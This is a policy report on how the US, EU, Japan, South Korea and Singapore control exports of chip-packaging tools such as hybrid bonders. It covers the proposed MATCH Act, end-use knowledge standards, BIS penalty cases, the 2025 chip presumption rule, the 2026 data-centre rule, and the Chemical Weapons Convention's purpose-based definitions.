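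Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act sets a demanding knowledge standard but covers few end uses. An exporter needs a permit, whatever the destination, if officials notify it of a prohibited use, or if it knows of one or has reasonable grounds to suspect one. But the prohibited uses are limited to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles that carry them, so the Act would not cover even a bonder for a conventional arms factory. Singapore is also the country whose bonder makers get no exemption from the US footnote 5 rule. The US rule therefore applies to the bonder makers whose home law is weakest, but only for tools on the US list.

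| Power | Trigger | What the exporter must know | Destinations | Unlisted bonder for AI memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 4 | Weapons of mass destruction; military end use; parts for illegally exported arms | Official notice, or awareness, which it must report | Outside the EU; embargoed countries for military end use | Not without a link to weapons |
| EU, Article 9 (used by the Netherlands) | Public security or human rights | Depends on the national measure | Depends on the national measure | Yes, if the government adopts a new measure |
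| Japan | Weapons of mass destruction; conventional weapons | Official notice; signs in the use or user, for conventional weapons only with specified goods | Most countries; notice only for trusted ones | Not without a link to weapons |
| South Korea | Weapons of mass destruction; conventional weapons | Knowledge or suspicion; official notice | Mainly countries outside the trusted group, including China | Not without a link to weapons |
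| Singapore | Weapons of mass destruction and their missiles | Official notice, knowledge or reasonable suspicion | All | Not without a link to those weapons |

Governments can send notices under all these catch-alls, but each notice must be based on one of the triggers. BIS has more discretion under section 744.23(b), where the restricted uses include making advanced chips.

A government that wants to block a sale might argue that the bonder will stack memory for a supercomputer that simulates nuclear explosions. The EU's wording, "in connection with", leaves some room for this argument. But the bonder only makes a component for a computer that scientists use for many purposes, so the link to nuclear weapons is weak without evidence about a particular factory and its customers. The link is weaker still for conventional weapons in the EU, where the equipment has to help make goods on a military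 list.

### The MATCH Act and the case for it

In April 2026, Republican and Democratic members of Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act (S. 4281 in the Senate and H.R. 8170 in the House) to push these governments towards US policy. The advocacy group FDD Action summarised the original proposal in *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). Allies would have 150 days to match US restrictions, after which BIS would extend US jurisdiction over their tools.

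Pete Ricketts, the bill's lead sponsor in the Senate, called the present controls a "patchwork of entity-based restrictions" that Beijing avoids by using front companies (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026). He also complained that US rules are stricter than those of close allies and that this puts American companies at a disadvantage. House sponsors put more weight on security. In the Office of Congressman Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, the chairman of the subcommittee on export controls argued that China was using American and allied machines to modernise its military.

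The bill's sponsors also worry that chipmakers buy equipment for older plants and later move it to advanced ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*. Moving the equipment can already require a US licence, but officials have to find out about the move. If controls covered all of a company's plants, it would gain nothing by buying for an older plant first.

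The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that allies may share the American concern, but no government wants to be the first to give up the Chinese market when its competitors might stay. This coordination problem applies to packaging tools because they come from several countries. If the Netherlands stopped Besi from selling a bonder, the buyer could try Hanmi or ASMPT. Even if the allies agreed to act together, the buyer could still turn to a Chinese supplier such as Piotech.

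### Two kinds of control in one bill

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) combines an item control with a facility control. The item control covers equipment that China cannot yet make well enough for itself. Officials would refuse licences to ship or service it anywhere in a "country of concern" (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea). Existing plants that remain foreign-owned would be exempt.

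The Departments of Commerce and State would decide which machines qualify. A machine would qualify if no country of concern makes it both in sufficient volume and at a comparable standard. Sufficient volume means enough to meet 75 percent of current demand from all those countries. The standard is comparable if advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be at least as willing to use the Chinese tool as the market leader's. Hybrid bonders might well qualify, but the bill does not name them or grinders.

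The Senate text names one group of packaging-related machines: all "through silicon via deposition and etch tools". The current US list covers via etchers only above certain thresholds, but the Senate text sets no minimum speed. It would also cover machines that line or fill the vias. Makers of camera sensors and other ordinary products that use vias would therefore lose access to these tools.

The facility control is closer to a catch-all. It restricts the export of "applicable items" to designated facilities. These items include anything that is or can be made subject to the EAR. A foreign-made machine qualifies if it has any US content or contains a chip that was presumably designed or made with US technology. Almost every modern bonder contains such a chip.

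Suppose Besi wants to sell SMIC a hybrid bonder that is EAR99. The footnote 5 rule does not cover the sale today because the bonder is unlisted. Under the bill, SMIC's plants would be designated regardless of what they make, and the chips in the bonder would make it an applicable item. If the Netherlands had not adopted a matching control by the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to prohibit the sale regardless of the bonder's classification, which is uncertain.

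The bill would also designate all Chinese toolmakers' plants, so the Arizona company could no longer sell those toolmakers unlisted bonders to copy.

Exporters might still not know which factories to avoid. Commerce and State would have to list the designated facilities every year, but the Senate text only requires them to send the list to congressional committees and announce that they have done so. Unless the regulations also named the factories, a company might have to work out for itself whether a less well-known plant was covered.

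### What the House changed

Michael Baumgartner, the bill's House sponsor, rewrote it twice. In April, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) gave allies more time and added an expiry date. In June, he offered a version for the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The table compares the June amendment with the Senate bill as introduced.

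| | Senate text, April 2026 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies | 150 days, plus one extension of up to 90 | 240 days, plus one extension of up to 60 |
| Licence decisions on exports | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Advanced chip plants | Those with Chinese owners or operators | Those in China, except existing plants that stay in foreign hands |
| Named companies | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, if US end-use or end-user controls applied to them on January 1, 2026 |
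| Chinese toolmakers | Covered | Covered |
| Affiliates and partners | Covered, including under joint research agreements | No general provision; officials must consider affiliates |
| Servicing | Licence needed, with a policy of denial | Licence needed |
| Foreign-made items | Any US content, or a chip presumably made with US technology | Any *controlled* US content, or such a chip |
| Minimum list of equipment | Everything that already needs a licence, all via deposition and etch tools, and several other groups | Entries 3B001 and 3B002, and certain lithography machines in 3B993 |
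| Expiry | None | Five years after enactment |

The Senate text sets a maximum period of 240 days, while the House amendment starts at 240 days and allows an extension to 300. Even 300 days is short for a government that needs new legal powers. To satisfy either version, an ally would need to restrict nearly all goods going to particular chip plants, even without a link to weapons. Singapore would probably have to amend its Act. The Netherlands could list more machines under Article 9, but a rule that covers everything down to moulding resin would be a new use of that power. An ally may instead adopt other policies with the same practical effect, and officials could accept informal limits on sales to avoid a confrontation.

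A Chinese packaging company could use the same months to buy bonders. Both versions of the bill mention the danger of stockpiling, but they require officials to report on their efforts to prevent it only when seeking an extension.

The Senate text also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It calls for the administration to encourage countrywide controls on *covered* equipment, but the certificate for a compliant ally refers to controls on "all semiconductor manufacturing equipment". Under a literal reading, a country that adopted exactly the controls the United States requested might not qualify for the certificate. The House amendment uses the same category in both places.

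Its minimum list is much less demanding for packaging. Fast via etchers and reveal etchers would remain on the list because they are in 3B001, but slower via etchers would not. Via deposition tools would be on it only if they matched one of the named entries. Neither version puts the bonders in 3B991 on the minimum list. Packaging tools would therefore be covered mainly by the facility control, unless officials decided to add them to the list.

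The word "controlled" in the June amendment matters less than it might seem, because a bonder whose American parts are all unlisted would pass the content test, but its chips would still make it an applicable item.

If an ally did not comply, both versions would let the Commerce Department restrict what companies may do with essential components. For example, a US supplier of motion controllers could be barred from selling them to a Dutch bonder maker for machines going to SMIC, so an end-use control on the American part would also restrict the Dutch machine.

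In both texts, servicing includes installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes servicing as the part of the bill with the greatest potential impact. ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and the Japanese equipment company Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at chip factories, and some experts suggest that without these staff the tools would stop working within a year. That estimate is for lithography and etching machines and may not hold for bonders. Still, unlike a rule on new sales, a servicing ban would affect tools already in China.

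The House amendment is less strict about servicing. It requires a licence, but its main provisions do not set a presumption of denial. A later reporting requirement refers to reviewing service applications "under the same standard", which could mean either the presumption of denial that applies to exports or just equal treatment of American and allied companies.

### Is a packaging plant a covered facility?

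Both versions cover a plant "engaged in the production of advanced-node integrated circuits". They use the EAR's definition of "advanced-node integrated circuits" (section 772.1), but neither defines "production". Whether they cover a separate packaging house may therefore depend on whether the back-end exclusion applies.

The exclusion probably does not carry over with the borrowed definition, because it is in section 744.23, not section 772.1. If Congress meant "production" in its general EAR sense, a Chinese packaging house that assembles advanced processors would be engaged in producing them. American and foreign suppliers would then need a licence to sell it almost anything.

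The packaging house could reply that someone else had produced the chips and that they were already advanced when they arrived. That reply is weaker when stacking makes the memory advanced. The Commerce Department would also write the regulations, and it might apply its existing rule on chip factories, including the exclusion. Neither text clearly prevents this.

The Senate version depends less on the answer because it also covers partners. If a packaging house has a joint development agreement with Huawei, all its plants are covered, including one that packages chips for washing machines. An ordinary contract to package chips is not obviously a "collaboration agreement", but the text adds "other similar type of arrangement", which a cautious supplier might read broadly.

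| Packaging plant in China | Senate text | House amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Chinese company, assembling advanced processors | Depends on "production" | Depends on "production" |
| Independent Chinese company, with a Huawei joint development agreement | Covered | Depends on "production" |
| Owned by SMIC | Covered | Covered |
| Owned by a South Korean memory company before enactment, with no Chinese partner | Not covered | Not covered |

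The South Korean company SK Hynix has a packaging plant in Chongqing that could have a different problem under the Senate text. The text exempts an existing "fabrication facility" from countrywide controls, and companies have argued before that this term means only the clean room where wafers are made. The plant might therefore not qualify, and if it didn't, it could not buy a via etcher or have one serviced. The House amendment uses the term "manufacturing facility", which fits a packaging plant much better.

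The versions also differ on future changes to the definition of an advanced chip. The House amendment uses the definition in effect on January 1, 2026. The Senate text gives no date, so BIS could arguably extend the law to more packaging plants by adding a stacking test for logic chips to the definition. Congress could avoid much of this uncertainty by stating whether production includes assembly and packaging.

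### Objections abroad

The Dutch government objects mainly to the United States deciding what ASML can sell to China. It called the bill's reach over those sales unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" and "extra-jurisdictional", and Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen insisted that the Netherlands must make its own export control decisions (People's Daily Online, *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction*, 2026). Money is also at stake, since Chinese customers account for about a fifth of ASML's net revenue (IO+, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 2026).

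The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objected on procedural grounds, saying, "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed." The Senate text is partly consistent with this view, since it describes a diplomatic agreement as the best and most sustainable way to align controls. But it sets a deadline for diplomacy and provides for American action if diplomacy fails. The June amendment added consultation with allies when officials choose which equipment and plants to control, but it kept the threat of American action.

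In South Korea, the concern is about Korean companies' factories in China. 고 (2026), in *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동*, reported that Samsung and SK Hynix could find it harder to expand their plants there or move them to newer processes, and that much depends on the exemption for existing foreign-owned plants. Neither version of the bill explains whether a new building on an old site counts as existing. The same article said the Korean companies could also benefit, because they would face less competition in memory if CXMT and YMTC advanced more slowly. These are industry concerns and not the position of the South Korean government.

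Chinese state media present the bill as an attack on other countries' sovereignty. People's Daily Online argued that because the United States has no monopoly on chipmaking equipment, it is using its own law to dictate policy to other countries that make it. The article also quoted a foreign ministry spokesperson on "economic coercion", but that comment was about the November rule on remote access to AI chips. Regulations that China's State Council issued in April 2026 allow countermeasures against foreign laws that China considers unlawfully extraterritorial. A Dutch toolmaker that obeyed the MATCH Act might therefore risk penalties in China, though it is not clear how China would apply the regulations.

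### Where the bill stands

As of December 8, 2026, the MATCH Act was not law. Its best chance of passing that year was as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill on military policy. In July, a news report posted on Senator Jim Banks' website said that a package of changes to the Senate's defence bill would include the MATCH Act (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Tech*, 2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already advanced a version by then. The House passed its own defence bill that month by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026).

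By late August the MATCH Act was part of the Senate's version, and three conservative groups were urging House leaders to keep it in the final law. Chalfant (2026), in *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*, also reported opposition from the White House and the technology industry.

In December, IO+ reported that the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego thought the bill was too broad and might slip to 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time. He still expected enough support for continued limits on China's access to advanced chip technology. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma, was due in Washington that week to argue against the bill, and Congress aimed to finish the defence legislation before the end of the year.

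## What the seller must know, and how well end-use controls have held

A US company that sells an unlisted bonder to an advanced chip factory breaks the end-use rule only if it has "knowledge" of what the factory makes. If the buyer is on the Entity List, no such knowledge is necessary, and a seller that never checked the list can still face a civil penalty. Almost all of BIS's recent penalties over chipmaking goods for China involve listed buyers.

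### Knowledge and red flags

Section 772.1 of the EAR gives "knowledge" a broader meaning than it has in everyday speech. It includes near-certainty about a fact and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregarded facts it had or wilfully avoided learning others. A seller can have knowledge of a use that has not begun, such as a memory line that a customer plans to open next year.

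The EAR don't quantify "high probability". Possibility alone can't be enough, since almost any precise bonder could in principle stack memory. But if a customer says it packages camera sensors and promises HBM from the same building in its investor presentation, the seller will struggle to claim ignorance.

Under BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, in supplement no. 3 to part 732, a seller that sees no red flags can normally accept the customer's account without checking it. If there is a red flag, the seller has to ask questions, and if the answers don't resolve the doubt, it should hold the shipment and go to BIS. BIS also tells companies not to "self-blind" by discouraging customers from volunteering details. What one employee knows can count as the company's knowledge, so if a service engineer sees HBM on a customer's line, the company may be treated as knowing about it even if its sales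 department never asked.

Some red flags apply to any export, such as a buyer that won't discuss the end use or turns down the installation and training normally sold with a machine. The December 2024 rule added others for chipmaking. They include a factory with older processes ordering equipment designed for advanced chips, a distributor with no factory ordering a tool that toolmakers usually customise, and a request to service a tool that someone has altered for more advanced work.

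The warning about equipment designed for advanced chips is less useful for packaging, because the same model of thermocompression bonder can assemble HBM, phone memory or car processors.

### Statements and inspections

BIS requires an end-user statement from China's Ministry of Commerce for most licence applications above $50,000. Sales that need no licence, including those of most unlisted packaging tools, do not require the statement. Many toolmakers ask the buyer for a private certificate anyway. The certificate shows that the seller asked, and if the buyer lied, BIS can act on the false written statement. But it records only what the buyer said it intended when signing.

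Sellers that use distributors may not get even that much information. The export control lawyer Fisher-Owens told Kharon (2026) that, until recently, exporters could insist on the full names of a Chinese distributor's customers. Beijing has since told companies to ignore certain US sanctions, and Fisher-Owens expects these names to become harder to get, although some Chinese companies will still cooperate to keep their suppliers happy.

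BIS can also send officers to check whether a machine is where the buyer said it would be. In China these visits follow a 2004 understanding between the two governments. The Ministry of Commerce arranges them and its officials attend, so the ministry can delay a visit and the buyer knows that one is coming. Since October 2022, BIS has been able to put a company on its Unverified List if the company's government prevents a check for 60 days. Listing brings extra paperwork and removes licence exceptions. After another 60 days, BIS can start moving the company to the Entity List. China became more cooperative soon after the policy began, and in December 2022 BIS took about two dozen Chinese companies off the Unverified List.

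An announced visit is a reasonable way to check whether a large machine is in the right building, but it is unlikely to show what a bonder was used for the week before.

### A bonder that changes jobs

Suppose a US company sells a thermocompression bonder to a Chinese packaging house that is not on the Entity List. The buyer shows the company orders for phone memory, and there are no red flags. The company ships the bonder without a licence.

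Two years later the packaging house wins a contract to stack HBM. Its engineers fit a different bond head and load a new recipe, the stored temperatures, forces and times that the machine follows. The bonder stays where it is, so there is no new sale or customs declaration for anyone to notice.

The seller has not broken the rule, because its liability depends on what it knew when it shipped the machine. If stacking HBM counts as production, the packaging house needs a US licence for an in-country transfer, and it certainly knows how it is using the machine. But it is a Chinese company in China, so BIS can realistically do no more than put it on the Entity List. That would block its next purchase of an American machine, but it could keep using the one it has.

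The seller becomes involved again if the customer wants parts or service. Under General Prohibition Ten of the EAR, a company may not service an item if it knows that someone has violated the regulations in connection with that item. An order for HBM bond heads would be a strong hint, as would a question about warping in stacks of very thin chips. A toolmaker that monitors its machines remotely might notice the new recipe within days. One with no service contract might never find out and has little commercial reason to want to. The warning against self-blinding applies to companies that avoid information on purpose, but it doesn't require sellers to install monitoring.

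### What the penalties were for

The public cases are about sellers that knew who the buyer was.

Exyte is a German engineering company that builds chip factories. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH*, its Chinese subsidiary arranged for local suppliers to deliver 884 unlisted items, mostly flowmeters and pressure transmitters, to SMIC Beijing between March 2021 and March 2022. The items were worth about $2.85 million. The subsidiary knew that SMIC would use them in a new chip factory, but it did not realise that US law applied to a delivery from one Chinese company to another. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Imposes Administrative Penalty on German Company* (2026) notes that BIS penalised Exyte for "causing" transfers that third parties made. Exyte investigated and reported itself, and in January 2026 it agreed to pay $1.5 million.

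In the much larger Applied Materials case, the company admitted 56 violations between November 2020 and July 2022, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*. The violations involved $126 million worth of ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties. All of the equipment fell under 3B991, the lightly controlled entry that also covers many packaging tools.

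Applied had normally shipped implanters to SMIC from a plant in Massachusetts. In 2020, as restrictions on SMIC became likely, it planned a "dual-build" process. Workers in Massachusetts would partly build each machine and send it with the remaining parts to a subsidiary in South Korea, which would finish it, test it and ship it to China. Applied's trade staff believed that enough work in Korea would "substantially transform" the machine into a foreign product outside US jurisdiction. That test comes from customs law and is not in the EAR. BIS concluded that the implanters were still American, because production had begun in the United States and nearly all the parts came from there.

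A maker of bonders could easily make the same mistake by moving final assembly to Malaysia. The order doesn't settle how much foreign work and how many foreign parts would make a machine foreign. BIS limited its reasoning to machines with "little or no" content shipped from elsewhere.

Applied Materials (2026) attributed the shipments to a misunderstanding of the regulations. BIS accepted that the misunderstanding was real but still imposed a $252.5 million penalty, which it described as twice the transaction value and the legal maximum.

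Two cases are closer to packaging. GlobalFoundries, an American contract chipmaker, sent wafers to SJ Semiconductor, a packaging house chosen by one of its Chinese customers. The arrangement was ordinary, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) found that GlobalFoundries had seen no red flags when the arrangement began in 2020. BIS put SJ Semiconductor on the Entity List that December, but GlobalFoundries kept shipping, which it blamed on a data-entry error. BIS (2024) imposed a reduced penalty of $500,000. Coastal PVA Technology, a small Californian company, sold brushes for chip production to SMIC, both directly and through distributors. Kharon reports that the company had no formal compliance procedures and did not know that SMIC's place on the Entity List also restricted sales of goods that no control list names.

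| Penalty announced | Company | Goods | Buyer | Penalty | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | GlobalFoundries | 74 shipments of wafers, $17.1 million | SJ Semiconductor | $500,000 | Entity List |
| January 2026 | Exyte | 884 unlisted items, $2.85 million | SMIC Beijing | $1.5 million | Entity List |
| February 2026 | Applied Materials | Ion implanters in 3B991, $126 million | SMIC and subsidiaries | $252.5 million | Entity List (55 charges); military end-use rule (1 charge) |
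| April 2026 | Coastal PVA | Unlisted brushes | SMIC Beijing and SMIC North | Over $1.5 million | Entity List |

Only one charge in the table rests on an end-use rule. In November 2020, before SMIC was on the Entity List, Applied tried to ship a $3.9 million implanter to a SMIC subsidiary. The shipment needed a licence under section 744.21, which covers military end use. Even for this charge, BIS did not have to prove that the machine would serve the Chinese military, because it had already sent Applied a letter naming SMIC and requiring a licence.

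None of the charges against Exyte or Applied involves section 744.23, because their conduct ended before BIS wrote that section in October 2022. The penalties came almost four years after Exyte's last transfer and three and a half years after Applied's last attempted shipment, so cases under section 744.23 may still be on the way. For now, the penalties are evidence that BIS can punish sales to named buyers, but very weak evidence about whether sellers find out what unnamed buyers do.

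It is also unclear how much the fines deter. The maximum is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000 per violation, and David Peters, who heads export enforcement at BIS, has called that insufficient (Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*). Applied's penalty was about 1 percent of its revenue in fiscal 2022. The company had estimated that losing SMIC would cost it more than $1 billion a year, so the fine equals roughly three months of that loss. The settlement's suspended three-year export ban may matter more. BIS can impose it if Applied fails to pay or to complete two audits of its China sales.

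### Letters to toolmakers

The letter Applied received on September 25, 2020 was an is-informed letter, the same kind of notice that section 744.23(b) now provides for advanced chips. It covered several kinds of equipment, including everything in 3B991, and after it nobody could dispute what Applied knew.

The letter stopped Applied's direct shipments but also gave the company a reason to look for another route, which shows a limit of such letters. The company applied for licences, but it also sped up the Korean plan, which it wrongly thought was legal. The day after the letter arrived, a managing director told staff to go into "hyper drive" on Korea.

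BIS has used letters to impose licence requirements faster than it can write rules. In 2022 it wrote to Applied, KLA and Lam Research, the three largest American toolmakers, requiring licences for equipment going to Chinese factories that made logic chips below 14 nanometres. It turned those requirements into general rules that October. Later letters reportedly stopped some American suppliers from shipping to SMIC's most advanced plant. In January 2025, BIS also amended the EAR to let it tell companies that particular foreign-made items are subject to US jurisdiction under a foreign direct product rule. A Singaporean bonder maker could therefore receive a letter too, but only if its machine already met the terms of one of those rules.

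### Sites and affiliates outside the restrictions

A seller can comply with every rule and still supply a restricted company's wider business. According to the Applied order, SMIC bought 180 tools from Applied for about $1.4 billion between 2016 and 2020. Most were classified as 3B991 or EAR99 and needed no licence, and many are still running. After SMIC was listed, Applied also kept shipping to SMIC affiliates that BIS had not listed. BIS does not allege that those shipments broke any rule, and the order doesn't describe where the machines ended up.

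*Fab Whack-A-Mole*, an October 2024 study of Chinese factory sites by the research firm SemiAnalysis, described two neighbouring SMIC buildings in Shanghai, one restricted and the other not, with an enclosed bridge that could carry wafers between them. A tool sold legally to the unrestricted building could work on wafers from the restricted one without being moved. The study was not a government finding, but BIS added its red flag on connected buildings five weeks later.

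The fullest official study is *Selling the Forges of the Future* (October 2025), by the House of Representatives' Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. It used data from the five largest toolmakers (Applied, Lam, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron) and found that Chinese customers bought $38 billion of their equipment in 2024. That was about 39 percent of the five companies' sales and 66 percent more than in 2022, the year the main controls began. The committee also highlighted SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn, chipmakers it linked to Huawei. Toolmakers could sell to them with few restrictions until BIS put them on the Entity List in December 2024.

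These figures show that controls on particular factories left most of the trade open, but not how many tools reached a restricted line. China was also building many plants for older types of chip in those years, and its companies had good reason to buy early in case the rules tightened. The five companies mainly make equipment for wafer factories, so the report has little on bonders and grinders.

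### One factory at a time, or the whole country

The committee concluded that the United States and its allies should restrict tools for China as a whole, and the MATCH Act would do this for some equipment. Supporters argue that a control on one factory treats it as separate from the company's other factories when the company doesn't. The company can move machines between plants, which worries the bill's sponsors. It can also train engineers on an unrestricted line and then transfer them, or set up a subsidiary with a new name. BIS has to discover each change before it can respond, whereas the machine's description and destination are enough to determine whether a countrywide rule applies.

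Relocation is a more serious problem for packaging tools than for lithography tools. A large lithography scanner is very hard to move without its maker's help, but a bonder is smaller and can go by truck to a building BIS doesn't know about. The bonder may not even have to move, since a new recipe is enough to switch it to HBM production.

Opponents reply that a countrywide ban costs far more and gives China a stronger reason to replace foreign tools. By the committee's own figures, a complete ban would put 39 percent of the five toolmakers' sales at risk, and much of that money pays for research. Applied's internal messages support part of this argument. The company believed that foreign rivals could quickly supply most of what it sold to SMIC and that the lost sales would never return. One manager wrote that competitors were "knocking on their door". Applied had an obvious interest in believing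 this, but it said so in private messages rather than in lobbying.

The argument about substitution is harder to judge, because China was trying to replace foreign tools long before 2022. According to the December 2024 rule (Federal Register, 2024), China's leaders have wanted an "independent and controllable" chip industry for decades. A ban could speed this up by forcing Chinese factories to buy domestic machines they would otherwise reject, giving local toolmakers revenue and practical experience. But controls on individual factories have some of the same effect, since any Chinese buyer can see that it might be restricted next.

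The effect of a countrywide ban therefore depends on who else can supply the machine. If only one or two allied companies can make a tool, a ban denies China something it can't soon replace. Bonders and grinders have many suppliers, some of them Chinese, so a ban by the United States alone would probably hurt American sellers more than Chinese packaging houses. A joint ban by all the main suppliers would be more effective, but it would also cut off many harmless buyers. The case for a countrywide ban is stronger for the fast via etchers that BIS already controls as tools for advanced packaging.

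### Presuming the worst unless someone vouches

A government can presume that a transaction is dangerous and let the exporter overcome the presumption with evidence. This is stricter than relying on the seller's knowledge but less strict than banning sales to a whole country. BIS did this in January 2025 for the chips that contract chipmakers and packaging houses make and package. The rule does not control bonders, grinders or any other packaging tool, and qualifying under it does not give a packaging house the right to buy tools.

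BIS had been relying on a red flag that required a chipmaker to suspect a controlled AI chip if a customer's product contained more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. But BIS found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits. A customer could also order a chip just under the threshold and have another company package it into something more powerful. The chipmaker often had no way to check, because its contract might forbid it to study the design. In 2024 a die matching one that TSMC had made for the Chinese designer Sophgo was found in a Huawei AI processor.

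Under the 2025 rule, any logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre or finer process, or with non-planar transistors, is presumed to be a controlled AI chip when a chipmaker or packaging house exports it. As BIS first wrote the rule, the exporter could overcome the presumption in any of three ways:

- An approved or authorised company designed the chip.
- The chipmaker packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the finished product passes a transistor test.
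- A packaging house on BIS's approved list packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

A product passes if it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. If it contains no HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. BIS doesn't mention 2028 in its explanation, but the 35 billion limit presumably still applies that year.

The exporter estimates the transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding up the dies in the package. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a die of 250 square millimetres has an approximate count of 25 billion and passes, but a package with two of them has 50 billion and fails. The packaging house's statement matters so much because the test depends on the finished package.

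The original lists named 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek, and 24 approved packaging houses, including Amkor, ASE and TSMC. BIS and other agencies vet these companies, and a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China cannot apply. "Authorised" designers, a temporary category for companies in Taiwan and certain partner countries, must give information about themselves to the chipmaker, which reports it to BIS every quarter.

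BIS has changed the system twice in 2026. Authorised status was due to become much narrower on April 13. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to December 31, to give companies more time to apply and BIS more time to process applications. After that date, a designer without approval can count as authorised for only 180 days, and only if it has applied by the deadline.

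The November change was stricter. If the designer or its ultimate parent is in one of several groups of countries of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, attestations from chipmakers and packaging houses no longer overcome the presumption, and only approved or authorised status does (이, 2026, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*). The aim is to stop Chinese-backed shell companies in Southeast Asia from ordering AI chips in pieces, each below the transistor limit, from factories in South Korea and Taiwan. Smaller designers had been the main users of the attestation routes, according to the article, which also reports concern about lost business for Samsung and the five other South Korean companies on the approved packaging list.

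Under the change, Chinese designers cannot become approved and an attestation no longer helps them, so a foreign chipmaker presumably has to treat even their small phone chips as controlled AI chips if they use an advanced process. BIS has accepted this drawback to avoid relying on what the chipmaker knows about its customer.

A presumption works for chips because BIS could base it on transistor count, which roughly tracks the danger, and because a few companies outside China can vouch for that count. Bonders have no comparable measure, and the company best placed to vouch for how a bonder is used is its Chinese buyer.

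### A duty that continues after delivery

The November 2026 rule also created section 744.24, an end-use control on data centres. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS calls it a "logical extension" of the limits on shipping AI chips to Chinese companies, which had been renting computing power abroad instead. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley notes that BIS had held since 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR.

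An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that AI chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 processors. Total processing performance is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a Chinese customer's work over several sites. The control does not cover HBM sold separately, and it exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

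The duty continues after the exporter delivers the chips. If a data centre in Malaysia buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese AI company above the limit, its owner or operator must obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster explains that this applies even if the company now holding the chips had no part in the original sale. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days from November 19, 2026, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. After that they "face future export restrictions".

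Section 744.23 already implies a continuing duty, since it treats a new end use for a bonder as a transfer. The data-centre rule makes that duty much more practical by naming the owner or operator as responsible, setting a numerical limit, and giving existing users a deadline to comply. A data centre also keeps records of who uses its processors so that it can bill them. BIS has more leverage over a data-centre operator too, since one in Malaysia, for example, will want more American chips in a year or two. A Chinese packaging house with a working bonder may need only spare parts, which it may be able to buy elsewhere.

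## Treaties and arrangements that define the forbidden thing by its purpose

The rules described so far come from individual governments and the EU. States have also had to choose between naming things and naming purposes in their agreements with one another, mostly about weapons whose ingredients have ordinary uses. Many of these agreements use a purpose test to define what is forbidden and a list to set what states must report and where inspectors look.

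### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which took effect in 1997, bars its 193 member states from developing, making, stockpiling, transferring or using chemical weapons. Under Article II, any toxic chemical, and any precursor used to make one, is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this a general-purpose criterion because the treaty defines what it forbids by purpose rather than by a list.

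The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and riot control by the police. A waterworks may therefore hold many tonnes of chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but an army that packs it into a bomb has a chemical weapon, even though chlorine is on none of the treaty's lists. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty, have attributed several chlorine attacks to Syrian government forces.

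Those lists are three schedules in an annex. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no use except as weapons, such as sarin. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which was used as a poison gas in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics. A state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medicine or protection. States declare plants that make more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical a year, and the OPCW can inspect sites that make more than 200 tonnes.

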